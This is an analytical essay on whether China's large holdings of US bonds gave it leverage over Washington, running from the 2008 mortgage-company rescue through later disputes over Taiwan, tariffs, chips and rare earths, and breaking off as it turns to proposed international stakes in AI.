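The Journal reported that senior Chinese leaders first learned the size of this exposure in July and August 2008 from published reports. Setser wondered whether his own research had been the source. The leaders then demanded regular briefings from the US Treasury. Paulson later wrote that losses on the bonds could have caused a "huge political problem" in China and damaged public confidence in the government.

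### Calls to Beijing

In July Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers to support the companies. Members of Congress attacked him in public, and he worried about how this looked in Beijing. He told the BBC that he called Chinese officials regularly because he "didn't want them to dump the securities on the market". He assured them that the hearings were political theatre and that Congress would act, although he was less certain than he sounded. Congress approved the powers at the end of the month.

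David McCormick, the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, spent much of the summer on the phone to the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), which manages China's reserves. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, he said the United States reached out to Europe and China to stop other governments from making the crisis worse.

According to The Japan Times (2015), Paulson asked Vice Premier Wang Qishan and the central bank governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, not to sell. They replied, "We won't sell, but we also won't buy until others begin to do so."

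Paulson also needed investors to keep buying new bonds from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which constantly sold them to repay old ones. His memoir, *On the Brink*, describes investors shying away from these sales by August. China could withdraw its money without selling any bonds, simply by not replacing those that matured. If $10 billion of its bonds matured in a month, the companies would have to raise that amount from other investors.

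### The Russian proposal

Paulson was in Beijing for the Olympics in August, when Russia went to war with Georgia. A senior person he has declined to name told him that Russia had proposed to China that the two countries sell Fannie and Freddie securities together. The aim was to force Washington to use its new emergency powers, according to Raw Story's (2010) account of his memoir. China refused. Paulson waited until he was back in the United States to tell President Bush.

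The Kremlin denied the story. HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also denied that China had ever discussed dumping the bonds with another country, though he said he hadn't seen the memoir. Both governments had reason to deny it whether or not it was true. But Paulson had only heard about the proposal from someone else, and The Washington Times (2010) noted that he wrote the book almost entirely from memory and from travel and call logs. Drezner urged caution when the story came out, according to RealClearWorld (2010).

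If Paulson's account is right, Russia was offering China a bad deal. China would have lost about $4 billion on paper for every 1 percent fall in the price of its Fannie and Freddie securities. It would have accepted that loss to force a rescue that Paulson was already working to arrange. An owner who only wants to sell also gets a better price if the other large owners don't sell, so a joint sale made sense mainly as a way to do damage.

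Paulson told the BBC that the message made him realize how vulnerable he was until the government took over the companies. The proposal may therefore have affected American policy even though China turned it down.

### The rescue

Paulson recalls telling Bush in the Oval Office on September 4 that he would move quickly and take Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by surprise. Three days later the government took control of both. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion of capital to keep it solvent, and bondholders lost nothing. Shareholders lost nearly everything, including the American banks that owned many of the preferred shares.

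Paulson phoned Zhou and Wang to explain the decision and told them that their investments were in good hands. Wang had told Paulson during the crisis, "We want to make sure you are going to protect our financial interests," according to a later book that Setser quotes.

The rescue did not fully reassure Beijing, because the US government still had not formally guaranteed the bonds. Talk that bondholders might take a loss caused an outcry in China, where newspapers printed "Fannie Mae" and "Freddie Mac" in English in their headlines. Fox Business' *China Flexed its Muscles Using U.S. Treasuries*, a Reuters report on leaked American cables, describes McCormick's two-day visit to Beijing that October. He argued that the promise of capital amounted to a guarantee and would last as long as the companies did. His hosts said that lower-level officials could not take on more risk until their leaders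 stopped worrying about American banks and mortgage companies.

### When the Chinese moved their money

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. The Reserve Primary Fund, the money-market fund in which the China Investment Corporation had $5.4 billion, held some of Lehman's short-term debt. Investors in such a fund expect to withdraw a dollar for every dollar they put in, but after Lehman defaulted, Reserve Primary could no longer pay that much.

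Paulson writes, in a passage Setser quotes, that McCormick then rushed into his office to say "the Chinese are moving their money". Chinese banks were withdrawing large sums from money-market funds and cutting their overnight lending, and Chinese holders of Fannie and Freddie debt were switching to shorter-term bonds. Zhou confirmed the withdrawals but said nobody was coordinating them, and promised to give the institutions guidance. They soon reversed course, but Washington had also guaranteed money-market funds by then, so some might have returned without being told to.

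Summers had worried in 2004 about a handful of governments making political decisions, but these withdrawals looked more like an ordinary bank run. A Chinese bank with $500 million in a fund could withdraw it without moving the market, so it had little reason to worry about the effect, whereas SAFE, which held hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds, did. China's exposure could restrain the other institutions only if Beijing gave them orders, and China's central bank intervened after the damage had begun.

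SAFE had also stopped lending its Treasuries. The owner of a Treasury can lend it overnight to a securities dealer in exchange for cash, and SAFE feared that a dealer would fail before returning the bond. On October 9 Liu Jiahua, a senior SAFE official, told American diplomats that SAFE might consider resuming the loans if the Federal Reserve or another US agency guaranteed the dealers. Washington doesn't appear to have offered such a guarantee. The Journal reported that China rejected American pleas to resume lending, and that its decision disrupted trading in Treasuries.

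China also stayed out of the effort to save Morgan Stanley, which badly needed capital. Paulson told the Miller Center that Bush was ready to call President Hu Jintao about the bank, but the Chinese pulled back and the call became pointless. Mitsubishi, a Japanese bank, invested instead.

### What happened to the bonds

China's holdings of Agency bonds slipped from $527 billion in June 2008 to about $490 billion at the end of the year, even though its reserves were still growing. Setser thinks China may simply have let bonds mature. Paulson described China's conduct more favorably, crediting Beijing with "admirable resolve" in keeping its American securities and, in The American Interest's *It Could Have Been a Lot Worse* (2010), calling the Chinese constructive and supportive.

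Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, take a harsher view. They describe China and Russia as dumping Agency debt, with China selling nearly $50 billion between June and December and Russia selling $170 billion during the year. By their account, the gap between Agency and Treasury yields soared, and banks that had borrowed against Agency bonds had to put up more collateral. They say this worsened the credit crunch and Washington had to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

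The timing doesn't support much of that argument. The takeover came on September 7, so Chinese sales later in the year can't have caused it. Investors were also abandoning the companies because of their mortgage losses, and anyone who moved from Agency bonds to Treasuries widened the gap between their yields. Russia sold enough to make matters worse, but the companies would have needed capital even without those sales.

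Wang told Senator Chuck Hagel in mid-October that China had sold no Agency bonds and had recently bought new ones at Washington's request, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. SAFE officials told the embassy that they had kept their total holdings steady but switched from long-term to short-term Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds.

That switch made it easier for China to leave, because short-term bonds lose much less value when yields rise and soon repay their owner without a sale. China could therefore truthfully say it hadn't left, while reducing the losses it would take if it did.

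The available data can't settle whether China sold. Setser estimated in a CFR post that China held about $595 billion of Agency bonds at the end of October 2008, roughly $100 billion more than the later figure for December. The sales in dispute are less than half that difference.

China kept its money in the United States, though, moving from the mortgage companies' debt to that of the government that had just rescued them. Its reported Treasuries rose from $535 billion in June to $727 billion in December, according to the U.S. Treasury, an increase several times as large as the drop in its Agency bonds.

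China's holdings of Agency bonds fell most after Paulson left office in January 2009, dropping rapidly in 2009 and 2010 and settling at around $200 billion. The Federal Reserve had announced in November 2008 that it would buy Agency debt and mortgage securities to make home loans cheaper. It bought $1.25 trillion of the mortgage securities between January 2009 and March 2010, according to its *Agency Mortgage-Backed Securities (MBS) Purchase Program*. It also bought about $175 billion of Agency debt. Together, these purchases were almost five times as large as the reduction in China's holdings.

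These purchases protected the American mortgage market if China sold its holdings, but they also gave China less reason not to sell. The Federal Reserve was buying so much that China could sell without lowering the price much, which protected it from the losses that were supposed to deter it.

### Did China's stake affect what anyone did?

Fear of its own losses could explain why China didn't dump its American bonds in the summer of 2008. The New Republic's 2009 article *Peking Over Our Shoulder* argued that a sudden switch from buying to selling would devastate the rest of China's portfolio before China could sell it. Chinese leaders also faced unusual criticism at home, which a dramatic loss would have made worse. An anonymous essay that circulated online around October accused Zhou of colluding with Paulson to buy American bonds.

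But fear of loss also gave China a reason to sell. If Washington had made bondholders accept a 10 percent loss, China would have lost about $40 billion on its Fannie and Freddie securities. An investor who expects such a loss wants to sell before everyone else does. China held too much to sell quickly, so it kept most of the bonds, asked for assurances and shortened its maturities. Its exposure probably discouraged a sudden sale, but it also encouraged the quieter withdrawals that worried Paulson in September.

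Others thought China had used its position to get a rescue. Duck of Minerva's *Henry Paulson as "The Stabilizer"* (2008) quoted Drezner's instant analysis that pleasing foreign creditors was an important aim of the takeover. The National Interest said pressure from foreign governments helped explain the takeover's timing. The journalist David Wessel said Paulson spared the bondholders partly because so many were Chinese, according to Future of Capitalism's *David Wessel on Fannie, Hank Paulson, and China* (2012).

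Paulson did fear a Chinese sale, and Setser regards this as the best example of such a fear affecting American policy. Paulson was also unusually receptive. He had gone to China about seventy times while at Goldman Sachs and knew many Chinese leaders, so another Treasury Secretary might have made fewer calls.

Washington was much less careful with China's other investments. It let Lehman fail, and leaked cables suggest that SAFE lost heavily as a result. Chinese leaders were also upset that the US government had not backed Washington Mutual or Reserve Primary. If China's wishes had decided which companies Washington saved, we would expect it to have saved these too. The comparison isn't perfect, because China had far more money in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but they were also far more important to Americans.

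That importance is why Setser calls the rescue "overdetermined". Americans held about $3.7 trillion of the companies' $5.4 trillion of securities, and without the companies most Americans would have struggled to get a mortgage. Paulson calls their possible collapse catastrophic in his memoir, and it is hard to imagine him allowing it even if China had owned nothing. In a Council on Foreign Relations post, Setser later accepted Drezner's view that Chinese influence was not decisive, but maintained that the Chinese holdings weighed heavily on the decision-makers.

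China may still have affected the timing of the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which came only eight days before Lehman failed. Paulson told the Miller Center that Lehman's collapse would have been much worse if the two companies had still been unstable. If concern about China brought the rescue forward by even two weeks, China's stake helped the United States considerably. No document so far shows that this concern sped up the rescue, and the companies' inability to raise capital by the end of August was reason enough to act.

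China's best protection was that American banks and investors owned the same bonds, so Washington could not easily have imposed a loss on Beijing without imposing it on them too. Shared ownership does not protect against a freeze, which can target a single owner.

### A crisis without a quarrel

In 2008 both governments wanted the companies to survive and the bonds to keep their value. China also needed Americans to keep buying its exports, and Wang told Hagel he expected 2009 to be a "most difficult" year for demand in its main markets. Neither government had to choose between protecting its money and pursuing something it wanted more, so the crisis tested whether two governments with a shared interest could avoid a panic. That is much easier than restraining a government that wants to do harm.

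The closest thing to a security dispute came in October, when the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan. Liu said the sale made it harder to explain to the Chinese public why their government was supporting the United States. Wang told Hagel that he was less worried about the weapons than about the sale encouraging supporters of Taiwanese independence, but he said China would keep cooperating on the crisis. By then Washington had rescued the mortgage companies, so a Chinese attack on their bonds would have endangered a rescue that suited China.

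Russia had a serious quarrel with Washington that summer over its war with Georgia, and it got rid of far more Agency bonds than China did. This fits the idea that China's restraint depended on good relations. But Russia also exported far less to the United States than China did, and in the autumn it was spending its reserves to support the rouble as oil prices collapsed. It might have sold many of the bonds even without the war.

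## Disputes over Taiwan, trade and technology, 2009 to 2026

In 2008 both governments wanted the American mortgage companies to survive, but between 2009 and 2026 they quarrelled over Tibet, Taiwan, exchange rates, tariffs, computer chips and minerals. For most of that time, each had money within the other's reach. If financial exposure restrains opposing governments, it should have changed what one of them did in some of these disputes.

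### How to recognize restraint

A convincing case that financial exposure restrained a government must meet three conditions. Someone with power over the decision cites the exposure, preferably in private, where there is less need for an excuse. The government then drops, delays or weakens a planned action. Finally, no other explanation accounts for the change better. Paulson's phone calls in 2008 show that a senior official feared China would sell its Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds, but Washington would almost certainly have rescued the two companies anyway.

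Successful deterrence leaves little evidence. If a president's advisers never propose a policy because they assume China would sell bonds in response, historians will find no abandoned plan in the archives. Failed deterrence is easier to see, because a government that commits a hostile act was plainly not deterred from it, though it may have been deterred from something worse. Setser thinks nobody can say definitively which country has more leverage until a major crisis reveals it.

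Smaller disputes can still help rule out some explanations. China's reported Treasury holdings stayed above $1 trillion from 2010 to early 2022, apart from brief dips, while American policy changed a great deal. Changes in those holdings therefore probably don't explain the changes in policy.

### The Dalai Lama waits

In February 2009 Hillary Clinton, on her first trip as Secretary of State, said pressing China on human rights must not get in the way of work on the economic crisis, climate change and security. In Beijing she encouraged China to keep buying Treasuries. The Dalai Lama visited Washington that October, but President Obama put off meeting him until after his November trip to China. They met in February 2010.

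This episode is some of the better evidence for Chinese leverage. Clinton put the economic crisis first, asked for Chinese lending on the same trip and soon afterwards asked Kevin Rudd how to be tough with a banker. But Washington would have had enough reason to avoid an early quarrel even without the lending, because it wanted Chinese help with North Korea and a climate agreement, and China's spending at home was helping to revive the world economy.

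Obama met the Dalai Lama again in July 2011, while Congress was fighting over the debt limit and investors worried about an American default. China then held more than $1.1 trillion of Treasuries. If fear of angering a creditor had caused the first delay, Obama had much more reason to delay this meeting.

The Chinese government was more explicit about what it wanted in return for new lending. According to *Getting pushed around by China?*, a roundup of press comment in The Week, Premier Wen Jiabao said in March 2009 that he was worried about China's Treasuries and that China would not contribute more to the IMF without a greater say in its decisions. This was ordinary bargaining over a future loan, which China could refuse to make without losing anything on the bonds it already held.

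### Arms for Taiwan

On January 29, 2010, the Obama administration told Congress it planned to sell Taiwan $6.4 billion of weapons, including Patriot missiles and Black Hawk helicopters. China suspended military exchanges with the United States and threatened sanctions against the companies involved. Luo Yuan and others wanted to go further. The Pentagon's 2012 assessment, quoted in The Washington Times, also named General Zhu Chenghu, Colonel Ke Chunxiao and an editor at a state-run news outlet, who wanted China to "use its financial weapon to teach the United States a lesson".

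The arms sale to Taiwan went ahead, so Washington was clearly not deterred. China bought more Treasuries, even though it had a grievance and people were publicly urging it to sell them. Beijing may have been deterred from selling, but it was also buying dollars every month to hold down the renminbi, and selling Treasuries in protest would have interfered with that.

The package did leave out the new F-16 fighters that Taiwan wanted. In 2011 Obama offered to upgrade Taiwan's old F-16s instead, and in August 2019 President Trump approved the sale of 66 new ones for $8 billion. China held more than $1.1 trillion of Treasuries both times. Perhaps Obama feared that China would sell them and Trump did not, as Setser believes was generally true of Trump. If so, the holdings restrained one president but not the next, so they are a poor guarantee of restraint.

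### The currency label

A 1988 US law requires the Treasury to report on whether other countries manipulate their exchange rates to gain an unfair trade advantage. The Treasury called China a manipulator in 1994 but did not do so again until 2019. The label would have been justified for much of the time in between, when China was buying hundreds of billions of dollars a year to keep the renminbi cheap.

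Timothy Geithner, Obama's first Treasury Secretary, told senators in written answers in January 2009 that Obama believed China was manipulating its currency, but three months later his department declined to say so formally. In April 2010 he postponed the department's report on exchange rates and said that coming meetings offered a better way to make progress. China let the renminbi start rising again that June.

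Fear of offending the country's largest foreign lender would explain this well, but so would Geithner's own account that the delay was a bargaining tactic. The label also carried little penalty beyond further talks, so Washington gave up little by withholding it.

Trump had promised to label China a currency manipulator on his first day in office, but in April 2017 he decided not to, and said publicly that China was helping him with North Korea. The accusation was also out of date by then, because China had spent two years selling dollars to support the renminbi. The Treasury applied the label on August 5, 2019, hours after the renminbi fell past seven to the dollar during the tariff dispute, and removed it in January 2020, two days before the two countries signed a trade agreement. Decisions about the label followed the negotiations much more closely than China's currency purchases or its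 stock of bonds.

### Tariffs and chips, 2018 to 2022

Between July 2018 and September 2019, Trump imposed tariffs on roughly $360 billion a year of Chinese goods. In March 2018, before these tariffs took effect, Bloomberg Television asked Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington, whether China might respond by buying fewer Treasuries. Cui said China was looking at all options. Unlike Luo, Cui spoke for the government, but he gave no amount or date.

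Trump imposed the tariffs anyway. China responded with its own tariffs and bought far fewer American soybeans. Its reported Treasury holdings fell from about $1.2 trillion in mid-2018 to $1.07 trillion at the end of 2019, while the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 2.9 percent to 1.9 percent. Any sales were too small or too slow to cause Washington trouble.

China had a good reason not to sell more Treasuries. The renminbi fell by about a tenth against the dollar between the spring of 2018 and the autumn of 2019, which made Chinese goods cheaper for Americans and offset part of the tariffs. Selling Treasuries and buying renminbi would have pushed the currency up and reduced that offset.

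The chip controls of October 7, 2022, were a more serious blow. The United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence and the equipment to make them, in order to hold back the Chinese military. China's reported Treasury holdings were still about $900 billion. The ten-year yield was near 4 percent, a level it had briefly reached in late September for the first time since 2010, and the Bank of England was making emergency purchases of British government bonds. It was an unusually bad time to risk a Chinese sale of Treasuries, which suggests that the administration did not much fear one.

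China complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it restricted purchases of chips from the American company Micron and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. He presented this as good for American jobs.

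### A pause in April 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. At first investors bought Treasuries for safety, and the ten-year yield dropped below 4 percent. According to Fox Business' *Bessent warns China on currency moves*, the yield touched 4.5 percent the following week, even though share prices were falling. On April 9 Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days.

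Dobrev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements*, reconstructed the trading minute by minute. On the morning of April 7, a false rumour of a tariff pause set off heavy selling of Treasury futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the bonds later. Within minutes of 10:10 a.m., sales started by sellers exceeded purchases started by buyers by over $2 billion. The market stayed fragile for two more days while investors waited to see who would bid at the government's auction of ten-year notes at 1 p.m. on April 9. The auction went well, and the pause came about twenty minutes later.

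Trump more or less confirmed that bonds had influenced the decision. He told reporters that the bond market was "very tricky", that he had been watching it, and that people had been "getting a little queasy" the night before, the Daily Herald reported. He also said, more vaguely, that people were "getting a little bit yippy, a little bit afraid". PolitiFact's *What is the bond market and why is it so important* notes that he said this a day after the S&P 500 had fallen 19 percent from its peak. The economist Jeremy Stein (2025) had little doubt that worries about bonds caused the decision. Falling shares and the risk of a recession probably contributed, but Trump had put up with falling shares for a week.

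So rising yields probably did make an American president retreat. Whether China had anything to do with it depends on who was selling.

#### Who sold

Hedge funds were the sellers that officials and researchers could identify most clearly. Many had made swap-spread trades. In such a trade, a fund might borrow $1 billion overnight against ten-year Treasuries that yield 4.5 percent. It also signs a swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed 4 percent and receives a rate that moves with overnight borrowing costs. The payments it receives roughly cover the interest on its loan, so it keeps the half-point difference between the Treasury yield and the fixed rate. It also profits if the Treasury yield falls towards the swap rate. If the gap widens by a fifth of a percentage point, the fund loses about $16 million. A fund that put up only $20 million of its own money has then lost most of it and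 may have to sell the bonds.

Hedge funds had built up large positions in this trade because they expected looser bank rules to lead banks to buy more Treasuries. The tariffs moved the gap against them. Monin (2026), in *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*, used confidential filings to estimate that the funds cut these positions by about $60 billion in April, a fifth of the total, and by another $40 billion in May.

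Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's securities portfolio, thought hedge funds' retreat had probably added to the rise in yields (*Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions*, 2025). He reported that by April 11 longer-term yields were about 30 basis points above their April 2 level. By Beltran and colleagues' short-run estimate, foreign governments would have to sell $50 billion to $75 billion of Treasuries to raise yields that much. Hedge funds are different sellers, but $60 billion falls within that range.

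Caixin Global's *Sell-Off in Treasuries Threatens U.S. as Safe Haven* (2025) also attributed the sell-off to hedge funds rather than large-scale foreign selling. In its account, the funds were abandoning a second strategy, the basis trade, in which a fund buys Treasuries with borrowed money and sells futures against them. Perli found no evidence of this, because the funds could still borrow cheaply overnight. Their continued access to cheap borrowing is also evidence against Chinese pressure through the state banks that help finance hedge funds, since overnight borrowing should have become harder or more expensive if those banks had withdrawn their lending.

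Private foreign investors sold a net $46.8 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in April 2025, while foreign governments bought a net $6 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for April* (2025). Governments did sell American assets that month, mainly a net $33.2 billion of shares.

China's recorded Treasuries fell by $8.2 billion to $757 billion, while Belgium's rose by $8.9 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Foreign Holdings of US Treasuries Still Near Record High* (2025). If China owned some of the bonds recorded in Belgium, it may have sold nothing. Canada's holdings fell the most, by $58 billion, according to Reuters' *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries in April show modest fall from peak* (2025). Canada was in its own tariff dispute with Trump, but its recorded holdings often swing by that much as banks and hedge funds trade.

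#### The case that foreigners did it

Some people in the market thought foreign selling was much more important. Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported that Jonathan Cohn, a strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura, saw signs of "heavy foreign real money selling", meaning sales by investors who use their own money. Cohn's evidence was that Treasuries had done worse than swaps, but hedge funds leaving the swap-spread trade would have the same effect, and Cohn thought they were probably leaving too. BNY's *A Trio of Treasury Market Issues* is stronger evidence, because BNY is one of the largest custodians and saw some of the heaviest foreign selling in several years in the week to April 11.

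The Treasury's monthly figures can't rule out a brief Chinese attack. China could have sold $30 billion on April 7 and 8 and bought it back by the end of the month. The split between private and official investors is also unreliable, since a government that trades through a private dealer abroad can be recorded as a private investor.

More than 200 central banks and other foreign institutions keep securities at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and these holdings fell by $48 billion between late March and mid-June, according to Fortune's *Central banks have dumped $48 billion in Treasuries* (2025). But $17 billion of the decline came in a single week in June, long after the pause. The figures also tend to exaggerate sales. A Reuters columnist noted that the same accounts shrank by $238 billion in 2025, while foreign central banks sold only a net $34 billion of notes and bonds. Price changes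 and transfers to other custodians can explain much of the difference.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied throughout that foreign governments were responsible. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that on the day of the pause he blamed "deleveraging convulsions" among large investors who had borrowed heavily. Five days later he said "I have no evidence that it's sovereigns", in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent says Treasury has big toolkit if needed for bonds*. Bessent would probably have said this even if China had been selling, because admitting it would have encouraged Beijing and frightened other investors, but data published two months later were consistent with his denial.

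Trump's next move is the best evidence against Chinese leverage. He paused higher tariffs for most countries but raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 percent, which he would hardly have done if he had feared that China would sell Treasuries. He still could not safely ignore the bond market, because even after the pause the ten-year yield was back at 4.48 percent by April 11, according to Fortune's *Trump didn't care that the stock market was crashing* (2025).

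China's holdings could still have pushed yields up a little without China selling anything, if fear of Chinese sales led some investors to sell first. On April 8 the economist Ed Yardeni suggested that investors might be starting to worry about sales by "the Chinese and other foreigners", CBS News reported. Nobody has measured how many investors had this worry, and the hedge funds had simpler reasons to sell.

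#### Why China held back

Nye argued that China would not sell its US bonds because it needed American customers. That reason should have been much weaker in April 2025, after tariffs of 125 percent on top of earlier ones had cut off many Chinese exporters from those customers. China still did not visibly dump its bonds.

China may have hoped to win its American customers back. It partly did in May, when the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days. China was also under pressure to let the renminbi fall, and in April the currency reached its weakest level since 2007. Bessent publicly warned China not to devalue. Devaluation was a different threat from dumping Treasuries, and China could not easily do both.

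In Reuters' *No risk of Beijing weaponizing treasuries, says Bessent*, Bessent also said he was sure the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would act together if a foreign rival tried to destabilize the bond market for political gain. Trading became difficult that April, but the Federal Reserve did not have to buy bonds, and Perli thought conditions were nowhere near as bad as in March 2020.

Brookings' *Treasury market resilience ever more important* reports that market participants believed conditions would have become materially worse if Trump had not paused the tariffs or if the auction had gone badly. Selling at such a moment might do far more damage per dollar than the usual estimates imply. Langham and Bell (2025), economists at the asset manager Aberdeen, saw little evidence that China had been selling, but thought it might use well-timed sales to recruit other investors against American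 trade policy.

China had an opportunity for a financial attack when yields were high in September 2026, but there was no clear sign of one in the dollar or in China's reported holdings.

### Minerals instead of bonds

Two days after Trump announced the tariffs in April 2025, China retaliated by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used to make magnets that stay strong at high temperatures. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need these magnets, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of rare earths.

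Shortages appeared within weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for several days in May because it lacked magnets. In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would speed up licences and that the United States would lift new restrictions on exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. Trump announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths and that the United States would do its part in return.

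In October China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed the right to control some foreign products that contained tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

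In this case the United States made a concession after Chinese pressure, the president cited the minerals, and no other explanation fits as well. This suggests that effective leverage over Washington can leave evidence. That there is little such evidence for Treasuries is therefore a stronger sign that they gave China little leverage, although a threat that China carries out is always easier to see than one it keeps in reserve.

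The main difference between selling Treasuries and withholding rare earths is how the United States can respond. The Federal Reserve can create dollars to buy any Treasuries China sells, but it can't replace the dysprosium and other rare earths China withholds. China also loses very little by withholding them. American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals were worth only about $170 million in 2024, whereas a 1 percent fall in the price of China's reported Treasuries would have cost it more than $7 billion. China can also use export licences to reward one company and punish another, which it can't do by selling bonds.

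Withholding minerals also has a weakness as leverage, because it encourages customers to find other suppliers. In the autumn of 2010, shipments of rare earths from China to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan then invested in an Australian mining company and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Replacing Chinese minerals still takes longer than responding to Chinese bond sales, because a new refinery takes years to build and the Federal Reserve can start buying bonds the same day.

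| Dispute | Financial threat | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and the Dalai Lama, 2009 | None in public | Softer US language; meeting delayed by about four months | Washington wanted help with the economy, climate and North Korea |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2010 | Chinese officers urged a bond sale | US sold the arms; China bought more Treasuries | China needed to buy dollars to hold down the renminbi |
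| Currency label, to 2019 | None in public | US withheld the label until August 2019 | Talks seemed more useful, and the label carried little penalty |
| US tariffs, 2018–2019 | Ambassador said China was considering all options | US imposed the tariffs; no disruptive sale | A weaker renminbi helped Chinese exporters |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | None in public | US imposed the controls; China later restricted metals | Neither side treated bonds as a useful weapon in this dispute |
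| US tariffs, April 2025 | Yields rose, with no sign of a Chinese attack | US paused most tariffs but raised those on China | Hedge funds sold; shares fell; recession looked more likely |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Bessent left open delisting Chinese companies | China imposed controls and won concessions | Minerals gave China more leverage and cost it less |

China's holdings of US bonds may have contributed to some US concessions, but only small ones. Washington delayed a meeting and withheld a label, but it sold weapons to Taiwan, imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and cut off China's access to advanced chips. China's own financial exposure did not stop it from restricting mineral exports. Neither government froze or seized the other's main financial assets, so these disputes are much weaker evidence of how a threat to do so would work. Such a threat is most likely in a crisis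 over Taiwan.

### What each side would lose over Taiwan

*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, examined what the G7 countries could do to China if it put Taiwan under serious pressure without invading. China might, for example, force ships bound for Taiwan to pass through customs in mainland ports, or cut the island's communications. The researchers interviewed officials in the United States and Europe and estimated the costs of several kinds of sanction.

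At one extreme, the G7 could cut off a small Chinese bank that served the military, as the United States did to the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over Iran and to the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea. Neither bank did much international business, and because both could still deal with other Chinese banks, their customers could keep getting dollars indirectly. Such a sanction would do little harm to China or anyone else.

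At the other extreme, the G7 could freeze the assets of China's central bank and its four largest commercial banks and shut them out of the dollar payment system. China had $3.3 trillion of reserves at the end of 2022, about 95 percent in foreign currency and the rest in gold. The four banks had another $586 billion abroad.

The G7 had much less money in China's banks, so the financial assets within each side's reach were far from balanced. Chinese banks would probably default on about $126 billion they owed to G7 banks, and Beijing would probably freeze the modest sums G7 banks held in renminbi.

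The larger cost to the G7 would come through trade. When a German company buys Chinese machinery, it usually pays in euros or dollars, and a Chinese bank has to receive the money. The researchers assumed that the four banks' share of China's trade and investment payments matched their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. On that assumption, about $3 trillion a year in payments would be at risk, in addition to the reserves.

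The $3 trillion measures disruption, not loss. A shipment that arrives three months late because the buyer had to find another bank counts at its full value, though the delay costs far less. Over time Chinese companies would move to banks that were not under sanctions. The renminbi would fall, making Chinese exports cheaper and hurting competing exporters elsewhere. China would keep earning dollars through its trade surplus, so it could probably avoid running out of foreign currency, as Britain nearly did in 1956.

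The Atlantic Council doubted that sweeping financial sanctions would be a credible deterrent, because they would hurt both sides. The officials in the discussions nearly all agreed that the G7 would impose sanctions if China used force to seize Taiwan, but they agreed much less about anything short of that.

Beijing has about $3.7 trillion of foreign-currency reserves and bank assets at stake. Suppose it expects a 90 percent chance of a full freeze if it invades Taiwan and a 20 percent chance if it imposes customs inspections. If it treats frozen money as lost, its expected loss is about $3.3 trillion for the invasion and $740 billion for the inspections. The threat of a freeze is therefore a stronger deterrent to an invasion than to the milder acts that Taiwanese officials consider most likely, though leaders who have decided to invade may care least about money.

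Narrower sanctions would cost less to impose, but China could retaliate. Measures against its aircraft industry would directly affect at least $2.2 billion of G7 exports, while Chinese retaliation could affect another $33 billion of aircraft and parts. *Retaliation and resistance* (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study focused on this problem, compared China's ability to retaliate to a nuclear power's ability to strike back after an attack, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing could restrict exports of critical goods and the activities of foreign investors. A year later, its restrictions on rare earth exports showed how effective export controls could be.

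Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience*, a summary of the follow-up study, warned that China was also becoming better able to withstand sanctions. China has built a payment system for renminbi, and each such improvement reduces what Beijing expects to lose from sanctions, but in 2022 the main American system for large dollar payments settled forty times as many transactions.

Even sanctions that China could not evade might work too slowly. The 2023 study cited war games suggesting that Taiwan, without military help, could not hold out long enough for sanctions alone to weaken China's forces. The Atlantic Council concluded that economic threats could support military deterrence but not replace it.

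American lawmakers have proposed making the threat more believable by requiring sanctions if China invades Taiwan. Congress used the same approach in the dispute over audits, and China gave way. But in that dispute, a small concession was enough to keep Chinese companies' access to New York's stock exchanges. To avoid sanctions under a Taiwan law, Beijing would have to give up something it values far more, and it would have several years' warning to move its money.

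## What the record implies for deliberate stakes in AI

China bought US Treasuries to keep its currency cheap, and any restraint that resulted was a side effect. Several writers now propose deliberately giving rival countries stakes in each other's AI. An AI stake is a claim on the value of another country's AI, such as shares in a company, a cut of its profits or part-ownership of a joint laboratory. Supporters hope that a government that profits from its rival's AI will be less inclined to attack it and will feel less pressure to build something better first.

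### A joint laboratory

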